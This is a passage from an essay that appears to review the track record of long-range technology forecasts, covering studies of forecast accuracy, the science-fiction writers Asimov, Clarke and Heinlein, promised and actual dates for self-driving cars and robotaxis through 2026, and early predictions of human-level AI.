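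This is strong evidence against the common belief that predicted dates are always too early. For the events in these two studies, adding a few years to every predicted date would have made about as many dates worse as better.

A timing error can only be calculated for an event that has happened. Kahn and Wiener forecast human hibernation, which has not happened, so their forecast has no error in years, even though any date before today was too early. Mullins analysed 423 forecasts, after removing twelve with extreme errors, and had no arrival date for 187 of them. If half of the 236 dated events came late, then 305 forecasts, or 72% of the total, were late or had not come true. This figure is rough because some of the 187 were predictions that a situation would stay the same, for which Mullins didn't look for a later date, and others were economic levels that a country may never reach.

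The reviews also have an opposite bias. Kott and Perconti point out that they could not count technologies that appeared without anyone predicting them, and the other reviews have the same gap. If nobody on a list foresaw a technology that was common twenty years later, the forecasters were too pessimistic about it, but the list does not include that mistake.

Some old forecasts seem pessimistic because it is hard to tell what they meant. The RAND study predicted that soldiers would have a light, rocket-type personal weapon by 1984, although the bazooka had appeared in 1942. Its participants presumably had something better in mind. Five of the twelve forecasts that Mullins removed for extreme errors were about events that had apparently happened before the forecaster wrote.

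So the direction of the error depends on which predictions a reviewer includes. Things that arrived were early about as often as they were late. But more than two thirds of the predictions Mullins counted as failures had no recorded arrival, so a forecaster's bigger risk was predicting something that would not happen. The balance between early and late may also reflect the sources, which were mostly official reports. Kurzweil, who wrote for a general audience and made bolder claims, clearly tended to predict dates that were too early.

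### Experts on whether, numbers on when

Fye and colleagues compared forecasts from expert judgement with forecasts from quantitative methods, such as extending a measured trend. The quantitative methods were the most accurate overall, but expert judgement produced the most forecasts of events that eventually occurred. Fye and colleagues concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen and quantitative methods at predicting when. That makes sense, because a specialist may know that nothing fundamental prevents an invention without having a good way to estimate how many years it will take.

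Mullins's data support only half of this. The table leaves out two methods with fewer than ten forecasts each.

| Method in Mullins | Forecasts | Right within 30% | Happened at all | Average miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extending a measured trend | 78 | 49% | 67% | 5.4 years |
| Describing a trend without numbers | 36 | 42% | 69% | 7.3 years |
| Mathematical models | 107 | 38% | 59% | 5.0 years |
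| Scenarios and games | 128 | 31% | 50% | 6.7 years |
| Expert judgement | 58 | 17% | 33% | 10.1 years |

Forecasts based on trends and models were again the most accurate on timing. But experts' forecasts were the least accurate on whether an event would happen, and only a third of their predictions were recorded as having come true. The events they predicted correctly happened on average six years sooner than they had said.

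All but one of the expert forecasts came from the 1964 RAND study, so the last row of the table mostly reflects that one project. All the forecasts that described a trend without numbers came from a single NASA report. Success rates also varied widely among the three reports that extended measured trends, from 68% for NASA to 43% for a United Nations study of population and 20% for a United Nations study of agriculture. With data like these, it is hard to separate the effect of the method from the effects of the author and subject.

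Mullins also compared each method with a random guess, which was supposed to be right 21% of the time, and reported that every method did better. The test doesn't show this, because Mullins looked for evidence that a method was worse than guessing and counted a lack of such evidence as success. Expert judgement scored 17%, below the guess. The 21% figure is based on the assumption that the event will happen within a 59-year period, with every year equally likely. Muehlhauser, whose organisation paid for the study, was not convinced by this benchmark or the one that Fye and colleagues used.

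Luu judged forecasters' methods by reading their explanations. Those who did badly tended to apply a few big ideas, such as exponential growth or quantum physics, to every subject without knowing the subjects well, and they rarely studied their own mistakes. Those who did well had deep knowledge of a field and learned from past errors. Luu's examples of success include the programmer Steve Yegge, whom he scored at 50%, and the early leaders of Microsoft, whose predictions lacked clear dates but accurately described which technologies would matter. The economist Bryan Caplan scored 100%, mostly by betting against other people's rash predictions.

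Luu admits that he picked the successful forecasters from memory, so this part of his review is weaker evidence than the rest. He already knew they had done well, and others with equally deep knowledge may have been wrong and then forgotten.

Luu's criticism of people who extend trends seems to contradict Mullins, who found that extending trends worked best, but they were mostly looking at different uses of a trend. A United Nations demographer who projects a city's population is predicting the same quantity that the trend measures. Patrick Dixon, a business writer whom Luu scored at 10%, saw that telephone lines were getting cheaper and predicted that homes would have a great many of them by 2005. He could infer little from the price trend about how many lines a family would want, and mobile phones and broadband soon gave people alternatives to an extra line.

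### Is the record fine or poor?

Holden Karnofsky, then a co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, had argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history, and a common objection was that nobody can predict so far ahead. *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* describes how he asked Arb to test that objection against the predictions of people who had thought about the future but had not become famous for being right about it. He chose the "Big Three" of science fiction because he remembered the phrase.

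Arb collected 475 files, about a third of the three writers' nonfiction, and extracted every prediction it could find. Its graders marked each one correct, incorrect or ambiguous, and rated its difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (not suggested by any existing trend). The results below cover predictions at least thirty years ahead and leave out the ambiguous ones. "Difficult" means a rating of 4 or 5.

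| Writer | All | About technology | Difficult | Difficult, about technology and clearly dated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 of 52 (44%) | 11 of 15 (73%) | 10 of 21 (48%) | 5 of 6 |
| Clarke | 129 of 277 (47%) | 85 of 167 (51%) | 14 of 24 (58%) | 6 of 11 |
| Heinlein | 19 of 60 (32%) | 14 of 34 (41%) | 1 of 17 (6%) | 0 of 1 |

In 1964 Asimov correctly predicted that by 2014 only uncrewed ships would have landed on Mars, and that people would read documents on their telephone screens. He wrongly expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Karnofsky thought Asimov's record was impressive, Clarke's solid and Heinlein's bad. He rated Heinlein's as bad because many of his correct predictions were obvious, such as that there would be no time travel. Leech judged all three to be neither great nor terrible.

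Leaving out the ambiguous cases raises all three writers' scores. If those cases count as failures, Asimov drops to 35%, Clarke to 40% and Heinlein to 28%. A larger problem is that most of the predictions had no clear date, so Arb usually assigned them the average lead time of the same writer's dated ones. The scores therefore show mainly whether things happened rather than when, and only 18 unambiguous predictions satisfy the strictest test in the last column.

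Readers also challenged individual grades. Heinlein wrote in 1949 that a continent-wide radar network run by an electronic brain would control all aircraft. Arb marked this correct, then changed the mark to ambiguous after a reader objected that no such central computer controls the world's aircraft. The reader still thought it a clear miss. The same reader thought Arb was too harsh in marking wrong Heinlein's prediction that space travel would come much sooner than fifty years, since Sputnik flew eight years later. One of Arb's researchers replied that the passage was about ordinary people retiring to the Moon, and the reader, after finding the book, agreed that the context favoured Arb's reading.

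Another reader wondered whether the choice of writers was as neutral as Karnofsky hoped. Science fiction may never become a classic if the future it depicts soon looks ridiculous, so the Big Three could have been better forecasters than most of their rivals.

Luu reviewed predictions by popular futurists and reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. He graded roughly the first half of a 1997 book by the physicist Michio Kaku and found 3% of its predictions right, or 6% if he gave full credit for one that was half right. He left out Kaku's many statements that something "may" happen, because no outcome could prove them wrong. Other writers on his list, such as Alvin Toffler, were too vague to score.

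Some of the disagreement is about facts, such as whether a computer controls all air traffic. Arb paid people who found errors of that kind. What Heinlein meant by space travel is also partly a factual question, and readers can often settle such questions by checking the original page. These corrections would probably change the scores by a few points. They could not close the gap between Kaku's 3% and Asimov's 44%, but both scores can be right because they describe different people.

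The rest of the disagreement between Muehlhauser and Karnofsky is about standards, for example in how they judge Kahn and Wiener. Both accept that about 45% of Kahn and Wiener's 100 innovations came true. Muehlhauser calls the pair hugely overconfident, because they wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the forecasts. He considered whether they meant something weaker, but their book then lists 25 "less likely" innovations at roughly even odds, give or take a factor of five. That implies a probability between 17% and 83% for each, so they must have put the main 100 above 83%.

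Karnofsky replies that overconfidence is a separate fault. He argues that people who make interesting long-range predictions often get 40–50% of them right, and that an idea with that chance of being right deserves attention even if its author was too sure of it. He accepts Armstrong's low scores for Kurzweil but still rates the record somewhere between "mediocre" and "fine".

Karnofsky's standard suits someone deciding whether a possibility is worth preparing for. It is too generous for someone who has to act on a date. Most of Arb's gradings did not test dates, and the studies that did found far more failures than successes. That person would also need to know how hard the predictions were to make, which Arb could only estimate in hindsight. One of Arb's researchers recalled often smirking at claims from the 1950s before realising that they had come true under other names.

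### Why so few old forecasts can be scored

Muehlhauser tried to learn from past long-range forecasts but found most of them uninformative. Many are too vague to check. The RAND study predicted that reliable weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988, but it did not define how accurate a "reliable" forecast had to be. It also predicted a central data store with "wide access" by 1991. If that describes the internet, the decade in which the prediction came true depends on whether "wide access" means thousands, millions or billions of users.

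Even a precisely worded forecast can be hard to check. A 1980 report predicted that 400 cities would have more than a million people in 2000, but the count depends on where each city's boundary is drawn. Mullins's team found figures only for other years, so they had to estimate the one for 2000. They confirmed the outcome of only 435 of the 761 forecasts that had seemed clear enough to assess. The success rate leaves out the other 43%, and nobody knows whether including them would have raised or lowered it.

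Past forecasters also rarely gave probabilities. Most said only "likely" or "possibly", or nothing about their confidence. This makes their results hard to judge, because being right half the time is good for someone who claimed 50% confidence and bad for someone who claimed 90%. Usually nobody recorded what other people expected at the time either, so most old forecasts, like Kurzweil's, lack a baseline. Few forecasters had much reason to try hard, because the organisers of even the most prominent exercises seem never to have checked the results.

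Muehlhauser thought the psychologist Philip Tetlock had come closest to avoiding these problems. Tetlock asked experts questions about politics and economics that each had a fixed set of answers, such as whether a country's borders would expand, shrink or stay the same. This let him compare the experts with random guessing, which would be right a third of the time on that question. But when he published his main results in 2005, most of the questions that had come due were about events no more than five years ahead. Some of the others were about events 25 years ahead, and the last of those come due in 2026.

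## Self-driving cars: promised dates and actual arrival

General Motors promised self-driving cars for 1960, and other companies later promised them for 2017, 2019, 2020 and 2021, but none arrived on time. By late 2026, people in 15 American cities could hail a driverless taxi, but nobody could buy a car that would drive itself wherever its owner wanted to go. Self-driving cars therefore either came a few years late or have still not arrived, depending on what was promised.

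### Promises since 1939

At the 1939 World's Fair in New York, GM's Futurama exhibit carried visitors over a model of the America of 1960, with automated highways. GM promised autonomous vehicles by 1960, promised them again at the 1964 fair, and in 2010 joined the Chinese carmaker SAIC in giving 2030 as the date for their arrival in Shanghai (Brooks, 2022, *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01*, drawing on Peter Norton's book *Autonorama*).

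Some planners hoped to make the problem easier by putting equipment in the road. In 1991 Congress asked for an automated road or test track by 1997, and in August 1997 the National Automated Highway System Consortium ran automated cars on a freeway near San Diego. The consortium met its deadline, but only with a demonstration, and the government stopped paying for the work in 1998. Brooks blames the excitement about fully self-driving cars, which made special roads seem unnecessary. That may explain why nobody revived the idea, but the funding ended more than ten years before Google started the project that became Waymo.

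Kurzweil's intelligent roads rested on the same idea, that the road would do much of the work.

After Google began its project in 2009, companies started to name dates only a few years away.

| Who, and when | For when | What was to happen | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| GM, 1939 | 1960 | Autonomous vehicles | Missed |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 2009 | Intelligent roads in use, mainly for long-distance travel | Missed |
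| Kurzweil, 1999 | 2019 | Automated driving systems on nearly all roads | Missed |
| Sergey Brin of Google, 2012 | 2017 | Ordinary people can experience self-driving cars | Only with an employee at the wheel |
| Nissan, 2013 | 2020 | Several commercially viable self-driving models | Missed; drivers still had to supervise |
| Ford, August 2016 | 2021 | A high-volume car for ride services, without steering wheel or pedals | Missed |
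| John Zimmer of Lyft, September 2016 | 2021 | Most Lyft rides are in self-driving cars | Missed |
| Elon Musk of Tesla, October 2016 | End of 2017 | A Tesla drives itself from Los Angeles to New York | Missed |
| GM, November 2017 | 2019 | Robotaxis at scale in dense cities | Missed; a limited service in 2022 |
| Musk, April 2019 | End of 2020 | A million Tesla robotaxis on the road | None |
| Musk, October 2025 | End of 2025 | 500 robotaxis in Austin | Cut a month later to about 60 |
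| Waymo, 2025 | 2026 | Riders in Miami, Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando | Met |
| Waymo, November 2025 | 2026 | Riders in San Diego, Las Vegas and Detroit | Two of three by early December |

Brin's prediction is the hardest of these to grade. In 2017 Waymo invited members of the public near Phoenix to ride in its cars, with an employee in the driver's seat. The grade depends on whether those rides count as ordinary people experiencing a self-driving car or as a test crew driving them around.

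Musk's prediction of a million robotaxis, by contrast, clearly failed. Brooks and the investor Kai-Fu Lee had promised to eat every autonomous Tesla taxi on the road on the last day of 2020, and there were none.

Unlike the rest, Waymo's recent promises were made only about a year ahead and were for new cities, when the service already ran in others. Waymo's *Safe, Routine, Ready* (2025) describes taking the human driver out of its cars in a new city as routine. A company can predict when it will finish a job much better when it has already done the job ten times, so these successes are weak evidence of how well anyone can predict when an invention will arrive.

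### Twenty predictions by executives

In 2017 Brooks copied a list of twenty predictions by industry leaders from a website about driverless cars, and he has republished it every year since. By the time of *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026), eighteen had come due, some of them seven years earlier. He counted none of these as met, either on time or since. Audi had one of the earliest dates, 2017, for a fully autonomous car.

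Brooks chose the list before he knew the outcomes, so he couldn't have picked out the failures. The total has changed slightly (in 2022 he counted 23 predictions, 17 of them due), but there were no successes in either count. The eighteen misses are still weaker evidence than they seem, because the companies watched one another and were betting on the same advances in machine learning, so they probably all made the same mistake.

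Brooks's claim that nobody has met the predictions even now depends on what "self-driving" means. Engineers use a scale from SAE International, a standards body for the car industry:

| Level | Who drives |
|---|---|
| 0 | The person does everything |
| 1 | The car helps with either steering or speed |
| 2 | The car handles both, and the person watches the road |
| 3 | The car drives in some conditions, and the person takes over when asked |
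| 4 | The car needs no one to take over, but only in certain places or weather |
| 5 | The car needs no one to take over anywhere |

According to Brooks, people in 2018 took "self-driving" to mean at least level 4, usually in a car that a family would own. The term has since come to refer more to taxis, and no company claims level 5. Much of Brooks's own score depends on whether today's taxis reach level 4.

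### Grading Brooks by the same rules

Most of Brooks's predictions from January 2018 take the form "no earlier than", which makes them easy to get right but not very informative about when something will happen. If he writes "no earlier than 2027" and the event happens in 2060, his prediction is correct, but anyone who planned for 2028 would have been badly misled. He acknowledges this and marks some of his correct predictions as too optimistic.

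| Brooks's prediction for the United States | No earlier than | Position at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in one major city, with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours | 2021 | Right, narrowly |
| A freeway lane reserved for driverless cars | 2021 | Right, but nobody is building one |
| Garages where cars park themselves | 2023 | Right, for the same reason |
| Driverless taxis in ten major cities | 2025 | Right, by about a year |
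| Electric cars make up 30% of new car sales | 2027 | Almost certainly right, but far too optimistic |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest cities | 2028 | Probably right |
| Driverless taxis in one major city, with free choice of stops | 2032 | Eight years too late, on a plain reading |

The first entry is close. Waymo began running driverless cars in Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix, in 2019 and opened the service to the general public in October 2020. A strict grader could say this made Brooks wrong by a few months, but he can fairly reply that Chandler isn't a major city and that the service was tiny. Cruise, GM's self-driving company, carried members of the public in parts of San Francisco in 2022.

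The electric-car prediction went wrong in the other direction. Electric cars were 1.7% of American sales in 2020, and Brooks calculated that reaching 30% by 2027 would take four doublings in seven years, or one every 21 months. The share doubled twice, to 7.3% in early 2023, but was only 7.5% two years later. It jumped to 10.5% in the third quarter of 2025 because buyers rushed to claim a tax credit before it ended. Brooks, who recalls that electric-car enthusiasts had called him a pessimist, now doubts that the share will reach even 12% in 2027.

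Brooks's 50-city prediction is more likely to fail than he thought. In January 2026 Waymo served five cities and had promised five more, so Brooks reasoned that it would have to quintuple in 2027 to prove him wrong, which he called unlikely. Waymo has since tripled to 15 cities. If it triples again in 2027, it will have 45, just short of 50.

Brooks's newest judgments have been his least accurate. In the same scorecard, he wrote that Tesla was not on a path to a real service and that the Cybercab, its planned taxi without a steering wheel, was years from realistic deployment. The public began hailing Cybercabs in Austin that September, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Cybercab without steering wheel and pedals expands public rides to Dallas* (2026). The service is small and new, but Brooks was wrong that deployment was years away.

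### Do remote helpers disqualify the taxis?

In his January 2025 scorecard, Brooks granted that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like" the one he had predicted would not arrive before 2032. He did not mark his prediction wrong, because Waymo's cars can get help from people in a control centre when they get stuck. He argues that "driverless" meant no human control at all, so a company that keeps people on call hasn't delivered what the industry promised.

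A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 gave him a useful example. Waymo's cars can treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request for a person to confirm that it is safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and so many requests arrived at once that the staff fell behind. Rows of waiting taxis blocked junctions until Waymo suspended the service.

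Critics could object that Brooks is changing the test in his own favour. His 2018 entry described the service as what Uber, Lyft and ordinary taxis already offered, and didn't mention support staff. He introduced a special category for such cases, "hemming and hawing", in his January 2025 scorecard, just when he would otherwise have had to record an eight-year miss. The strict test also lets him count the executives' predictions as false and his own as not yet refuted.

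He has a partial answer. In January 2019, years before the San Francisco service, he wrote beside another taxi prediction that driverless meant no human in the car "or even operating it remotely", so he didn't invent the rule after the fact. But Waymo's helpers advise the car rather than operate it. They answer queries from the car or suggest where it should go, and the car does the steering and braking. SAE's 2021 edition of the levels makes the same distinction and treats remote advice as compatible with level 4.

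Brooks wrote that people believed the cars needed help every few miles. California's regulator has since published figures, and Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports 161,824 stops for remote assistance between July and September 2026. That is about 4 for every 100 rides, or one every 200 miles. The count may leave out questions that staff answer while the car is moving, so the true rate could be higher, but it would have to be dozens of times higher to reach once every few miles.

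Brooks's better defence, which he emphasises less, is that his 2018 prediction specified arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points. After two dozen Waymo rides in 2025, he complained that the car chose where to collect him and rarely stopped at his house. Even so, most people would accept a half-block walk and still consider the service a taxi. The fairest assessment is that he was several years too pessimistic about what passengers would get, but can reasonably argue that he was right about companies still paying people to help the cars.

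### Robotaxis at the end of 2026

Waymo served 14 cities at the start of September 2026 and 15 by late October, although news reports in September disagreed about the number. Waymo's *Welcoming our first riders in Denver, San Diego, and Tampa* (2026) gives the total as 14 on 1 September, when the company opened to its first public riders in those three cities. Quartz (2026) had listed the other eleven in July: Atlanta, Austin, Dallas, Houston, Los Angeles, Miami, Nashville, Orlando, Phoenix, San Antonio and San Francisco. Herger (2026), in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, counted 13 metropolitan areas on 1 September. The fifteenth city was Las Vegas, where Waymo was still collecting names in August but was offering its "current" riders trips to the airport by 21 October.

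A city on the list may have only a small service. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Invites Riders in 3 New Cities! Now In 14* (2026) says the taxis don't cover whole cities, let alone their suburbs. In Las Vegas they covered 24 square miles. Service in a new city also usually starts with invited riders only. Dallas and Houston took their first passengers in February and opened to everyone in August.

Waymo doesn't publish its fleet size. It had 1,500 cars in May 2025, and by November 2026 it had 1,321 registered in Texas alone, according to Teslarati's *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026). Some of those registered cars may not have been carrying passengers.

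Waymo's paid rides rose from about 50,000 a week in May 2024 to more than 500,000 in 2026, according to Infobae's *Waymo permitirá que adolescentes de 13 a 17 años viajen solos* (2026). That is a tenfold rise in about two years, or a doubling roughly every seven months. In July Electrek reported that Waymo was aiming for a million rides a week by the end of the year. News reports in early December still put the figure at half a million, so Waymo will probably miss that target.

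Growth is slower in California, where Waymo has operated longest after Arizona. Hubbard puts its rides there at 1,528,823 in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week. That was a record and 50% more than a year earlier, which implies a doubling time of about 1.7 years. The weekly average was only 8% above the best week of the spring.

Waymo also had a setback in November, when three of its cars drove into a construction zone. The next day, another tried to get around police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on a San Francisco freeway. California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned the driverless cars from the state's freeways, and Waymo stopped commercial freeway rides in every market, according to Сега's *Waymo спря безпилотните таксита след инциденти* (2026), a Bulgarian news report. It had resumed them only at the end of July, after an earlier halt of more than two months.

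Tesla's robotaxi service grew quickly during 2026. It had begun in Austin in 2025 with about 30 cars and an employee in each front passenger seat. By November 2026 it ran around the clock in eight cities in Texas and Florida, with a supervised service around San Francisco, according to the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala (2026). Tesla had slightly more cars on the Texas register than Waymo, at 1,507, but had driven far fewer autonomous miles overall. It claimed ten million in December, though Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that the total may include supervised driving. Waymo had passed 270 million miles without a driver by the end of June.

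Zoox, which Amazon owns, uses vehicles with no steering wheel or pedals. When Brooks reviewed it in January 2026, it was giving free rides to approved applicants in small parts of Las Vegas and San Francisco, and he judged it about two years behind Waymo.

China has services on a similar scale to the American ones. Apollo Go, owned by the search company Baidu, began charging for driverless rides in Wuhan and Chongqing in 2022. Baidu reported a peak of more than 250,000 such rides a week in October 2025. Pony.ai and WeRide run smaller fleets in several Chinese cities.

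### How late is each kind of arrival?

Self-driving cars have no single delay, because the promises were about different things.

| Milestone | Promised | Arrived | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| A driverless service open to the public | 2017 (Google) | 2020, near Phoenix | 3 years |
| A driverless service in a dense city | 2019 (GM) | 2022 with limits, 2024 without most of them | 3 to 5 years |
| Ten American cities | 2021 (implied by Lyft) | February 2026 | More than 4 years |
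| A privately owned car that drives anywhere | 1960 (GM), 2017 (Audi) | Not yet | 66 and 9 years so far |
| Most trips | 2021 (Lyft, for its own rides) | Not yet | 5 years so far |

The first service arrived eight years after Brin's statement instead of the promised five, a stretch factor (actual time divided by promised time) of 1.6. His forecast was respectable by the standards of the larger reviews, although it would fail the rule that allows an error of 30%.

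The ten-city date comes from Engadget's *Waymo will start offering robotaxi rides in four more cities* (2026), which counted ten metropolitan areas once Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando had opened. Lyft never promised ten cities, but moving most of its passengers into self-driving cars would almost certainly have required serving at least that many, so 2021 is a reasonable deadline to use for Lyft.

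Private cars are the furthest behind. In November 2026 Tesla invited selected customers to buy a Cybercab for $29,990 plus $299 a month, with deliveries planned for December. The offer covers five Texas cities. The car has no steering wheel, so an owner can't take over where the software won't drive. Dow (2026) argued in *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel* that buyers would not be able to use it at all. Even if he is wrong, the car is far from level 5.

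The forecast for the last milestone depends heavily on the doubling time. The US government has estimated that Americans make about 1.1 billion trips a day by all means of transport. Half of those trips would be about 3.85 billion a week, nearly eight thousand times Waymo's half million weekly rides, a gap of about thirteen doublings. Waymo would close that gap in under eight years if its rides doubled every seven months, but would need about 22 years at California's recent rate. Neither rate is likely to last, since adoption usually slows as a market fills, but a forecaster in 2026 could reasonably defend dates more than a decade apart.

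### Why the cars were late

Ordinary driving turned out to be a small part of the problem. A car that can handle 99.9% of situations still quite often meets one it can't, and engineers have to find those cases before they can fix them. If something happens once in a million miles, a fleet has to drive about ten million miles to see it ten times. As engineers solve each problem, the remaining ones are rarer and take longer to find.

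Brooks encountered one of these cases outside his house. A delivery truck was parked on his steep street with a nine-foot load sticking out from its lift, and an empty Waymo tried to squeeze past. Brooks stood in its way and made it back up. It tried twice more before turning around, and he suspects that a remote helper had told it to. He thought any human driver would have understood the situation at once. The San Francisco power cut and the freeway construction zones were similar cases, and both came after Waymo had been carrying passengers for years.

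Proving that a car is safe takes even longer, because serious crashes are rare too. Brooks puts road deaths in the United States at about 35,000 a year. Americans drive roughly 3.2 trillion miles in that time, so there are about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles. Suppose a self-driving fleet were exactly as dangerous as human drivers. The chance that it would drive m miles without a death is

P = e^(−λm)

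where λ is the death rate per mile. That chance falls to 5% when m reaches about 270 million miles. A company that wants to show with 95% confidence that its cars kill fewer people than human drivers do would have to drive that far with no deaths at all, and further if there were any. Changing the software along the way weakens the proof, because the early miles belong to a different driver.

No company could have had that evidence by 2020. Waymo's total reached 270 million miles only in 2026. Injuries are more common than deaths, so injury rates can be compared sooner. Waymo reports that in five of its metropolitan areas, its cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had. This is the company's own analysis, but the difference is too large for chance to explain easily.

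Safety failures can also end a programme, so a single crash can make a forecast wrong by years. In 2023 a car run by Cruise, which had seemed to be leading the industry, dragged a woman along a San Francisco road after another car had hit her, and Cruise wasn't fully open about what had happened. GM suspended the service that year and closed it in December 2024.

Regulation explains only part of the delay. Arizona had hardly any rules restricting Waymo, but the company still didn't open a driverless service there until 2020. Tesla kept employees in its Austin cars although Texas law didn't require them. Regulators have had more influence on how far a working service can spread. California didn't approve Waymo's expansion to 18 counties until August 2026, and in November it withdrew the company's permission to drive on freeways.

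The cost of support staff also has more effect on the spread of self-driving taxis than on when they first arrive. A human taxi driver closes doors, cleans up and deals with breakdowns, but Waymo needs remote helpers, cleaners, people to plug in the cars, and gig workers who earn around $20 for jobs such as shutting a door that a passenger left open. Hubbard found that remote assistance held steady at 4.9 stops per 1,000 miles from one quarter to the next, so Waymo needs more help as its cars drive more. In the third quarter of 2026, 47.9% of those miles were driven with no passenger on board. Unless the cars start to need less help, removing the driver will save less than the forecasters of 2016 assumed.

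The companies that supply this support don't expect robotaxis to take over suddenly. Lyft looks after Waymo's cars in Nashville from an 80,000-square-foot depot. Sriram reports in *Lyft to expand Waymo robotaxi fleet in Nashville by year-end* that Lyft's finance chief, Michael Brous, said robotaxis would take "a long time" to grow to a meaningful size. Brous mentioned hardware, regulation, operations and a public backlash against AI.

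All of these causes delayed the cars, but some of the dates may also have been unrealistic from the start. Companies had good reasons to announce early dates, which attracted investors and engineers. Missing a date did them little harm, since rivals were missing theirs too. Tesla could even charge for the promise. Brooks says that many buyers paid for its self-driving software because they expected their cars to earn money as taxis. It is hard to say how many executives believed their own dates, but GM, Ford and others spent billions of dollars on the work, which suggests that at least some did.

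## Predictions about artificial intelligence: too early, then too late

Carmakers mostly promised self-driving cars too early. Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) in general have sometimes been too early and sometimes too late. In the 1950s and 1960s, several leading researchers wrongly expected machines to match human intelligence within a few decades. In the 2020s, AI systems began to pass tests of particular skills years before panels of researchers had expected.

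### Simon's predictions and other early misses

The best-known early predictions come from Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research who later won the Nobel prize in economics. In November 1957 he told a banquet of operations researchers in Pittsburgh what would happen within ten years. Simon and Newell (1958), in *Heuristic Problem Solving*, published the talk, and Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints much of it. Simon made four predictions:

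- A computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules kept it out.
- A computer would "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem".
- A computer would write music that critics accepted "as possessing considerable aesthetic value".
- Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or, in the full wording that Gigerenzer and Goldstein quote, of "qualitative statements about the characteristics of computer programs".

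IBM's Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, 40 years after the talk instead of 10, which is a stretch factor of 4. The theorem took about as long if we count a program's 1996 proof of the Robbins conjecture, but mathematicians had posed that problem in the 1930s, so the program proved the conjecture but didn't come up with it. Most theories in psychology still aren't computer programs. The music prediction is harder to grade because Simon said in the same talk that a competent judge already found one computer's compositions aesthetically interesting, so a lenient grader could have called the prediction nearly true that day.

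Simon admitted that he had very few working examples: one program that proved mathematical theorems, one that could tell two printed characters apart, and one that played a fair game of checkers. He expected the same methods to work on much messier problems. Young researchers believed that understanding great chess would mean understanding human intellect, according to a history of the field quoted in Muehlhauser's (2016) study of early AI forecasts. Deep Blue refuted that, because it played better than any person and could do almost nothing else. Even a correct prediction of when computers would master chess would therefore have been a poor guide to when general intelligence would arrive.

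Simon predicted which jobs people would keep much better than he predicted what machines would be able to do. In 1960 he wrote that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". No machine could do that in 1980. But Muehlhauser points out that Simon went on to say people would keep an economic advantage in rough physical work, in running some machinery and in face-to-face services. Langlois (2002) writes in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* that Simon's 1960 forecasts of how companies would divide work between people and machines by 1985 hold up remarkably well.

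In 1959 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that a useful artificial brain would take about 20 years. In 1962 he predicted that a machine able to take over the hardest problems in science would arrive in 1978, and in 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent" machine around 1994, give or take ten years. His central guesses were 16 to 24 years ahead, and all of them failed.

At least one famous failed prediction may not be genuine. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and the article carelessly called Alan Turing "Ronald", so a reviewer should probably leave the prediction out.

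The wider field was more cautious than these quotations suggest. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% expected them in 20 to 50 years, and 42% thought it would take longer. No such computer had appeared by 1992 or by 2022, so only the last group was right.

Picking the right forecaster at the time would have been hard. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that the optimistic 1956 proposal for the Dartmouth conference, where AI research began as a field, would have seemed the most reliable estimate available. But the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an outsider whom many AI researchers disliked, proved much closer to the truth.

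### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, tested whether predictions about AI follow a pattern. They used a database of 257 predictions made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities.

The predictions came in different forms, so Armstrong reduced each to a single year. If someone gave a range, he took the midpoint. If someone named a year with a 50% chance, he used that year, and for a group of experts he used the median answer. If someone had only given a date for AI somewhat below or above human level, he left it unadjusted, because the database had about as many of each.

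The predicted dates varied widely, and experts often differed by fifty years. But 34 of the 95 predictions (36%) put human-level AI between 16 and 25 years after they were made. A common explanation is that this is close enough to make the work seem important and far enough away that the predictor will have retired before anyone can check.

A constant distance can also be honest. Suppose someone believes that each year brings a chance p of the necessary breakthrough, and that nothing else indicates when it will come. The median wait is then

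ln(0.5) / ln(1 − p)

which is about 20 years if p is 3.4%. If the breakthrough hasn't come ten years later, the same person should still say 20 years. Such a forecaster would also have to admit that the wait could easily be 5 years or 60, and few of the predictors were that modest.

Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts did no better than non-experts, but this finding, one of the paper's best known, rested on a spreadsheet error. They had counted 21 of 62 expert predictions (34%) and 13 of 33 non-expert ones (39%) in the 16–25 year range, and the two sets of lead times looked almost identical. Katja Grace, who runs the research project AI Impacts, found that the column they had read as separating experts from non-experts recorded how each predictor had arrived at a date, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether expertise helps, but the clustering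 remains because it doesn't depend on who was an expert.

Armstrong and Sotala also rejected the popular theory that AI researchers predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from death. They estimated the predictor's life expectancy for 55 of the predictions, and only 12 of the dates (22%) fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. This test doesn't rule out the looser idea that people like to predict AI within their lifetimes, since someone who predicts that AI will arrive thirty years before their death also expects to see it.

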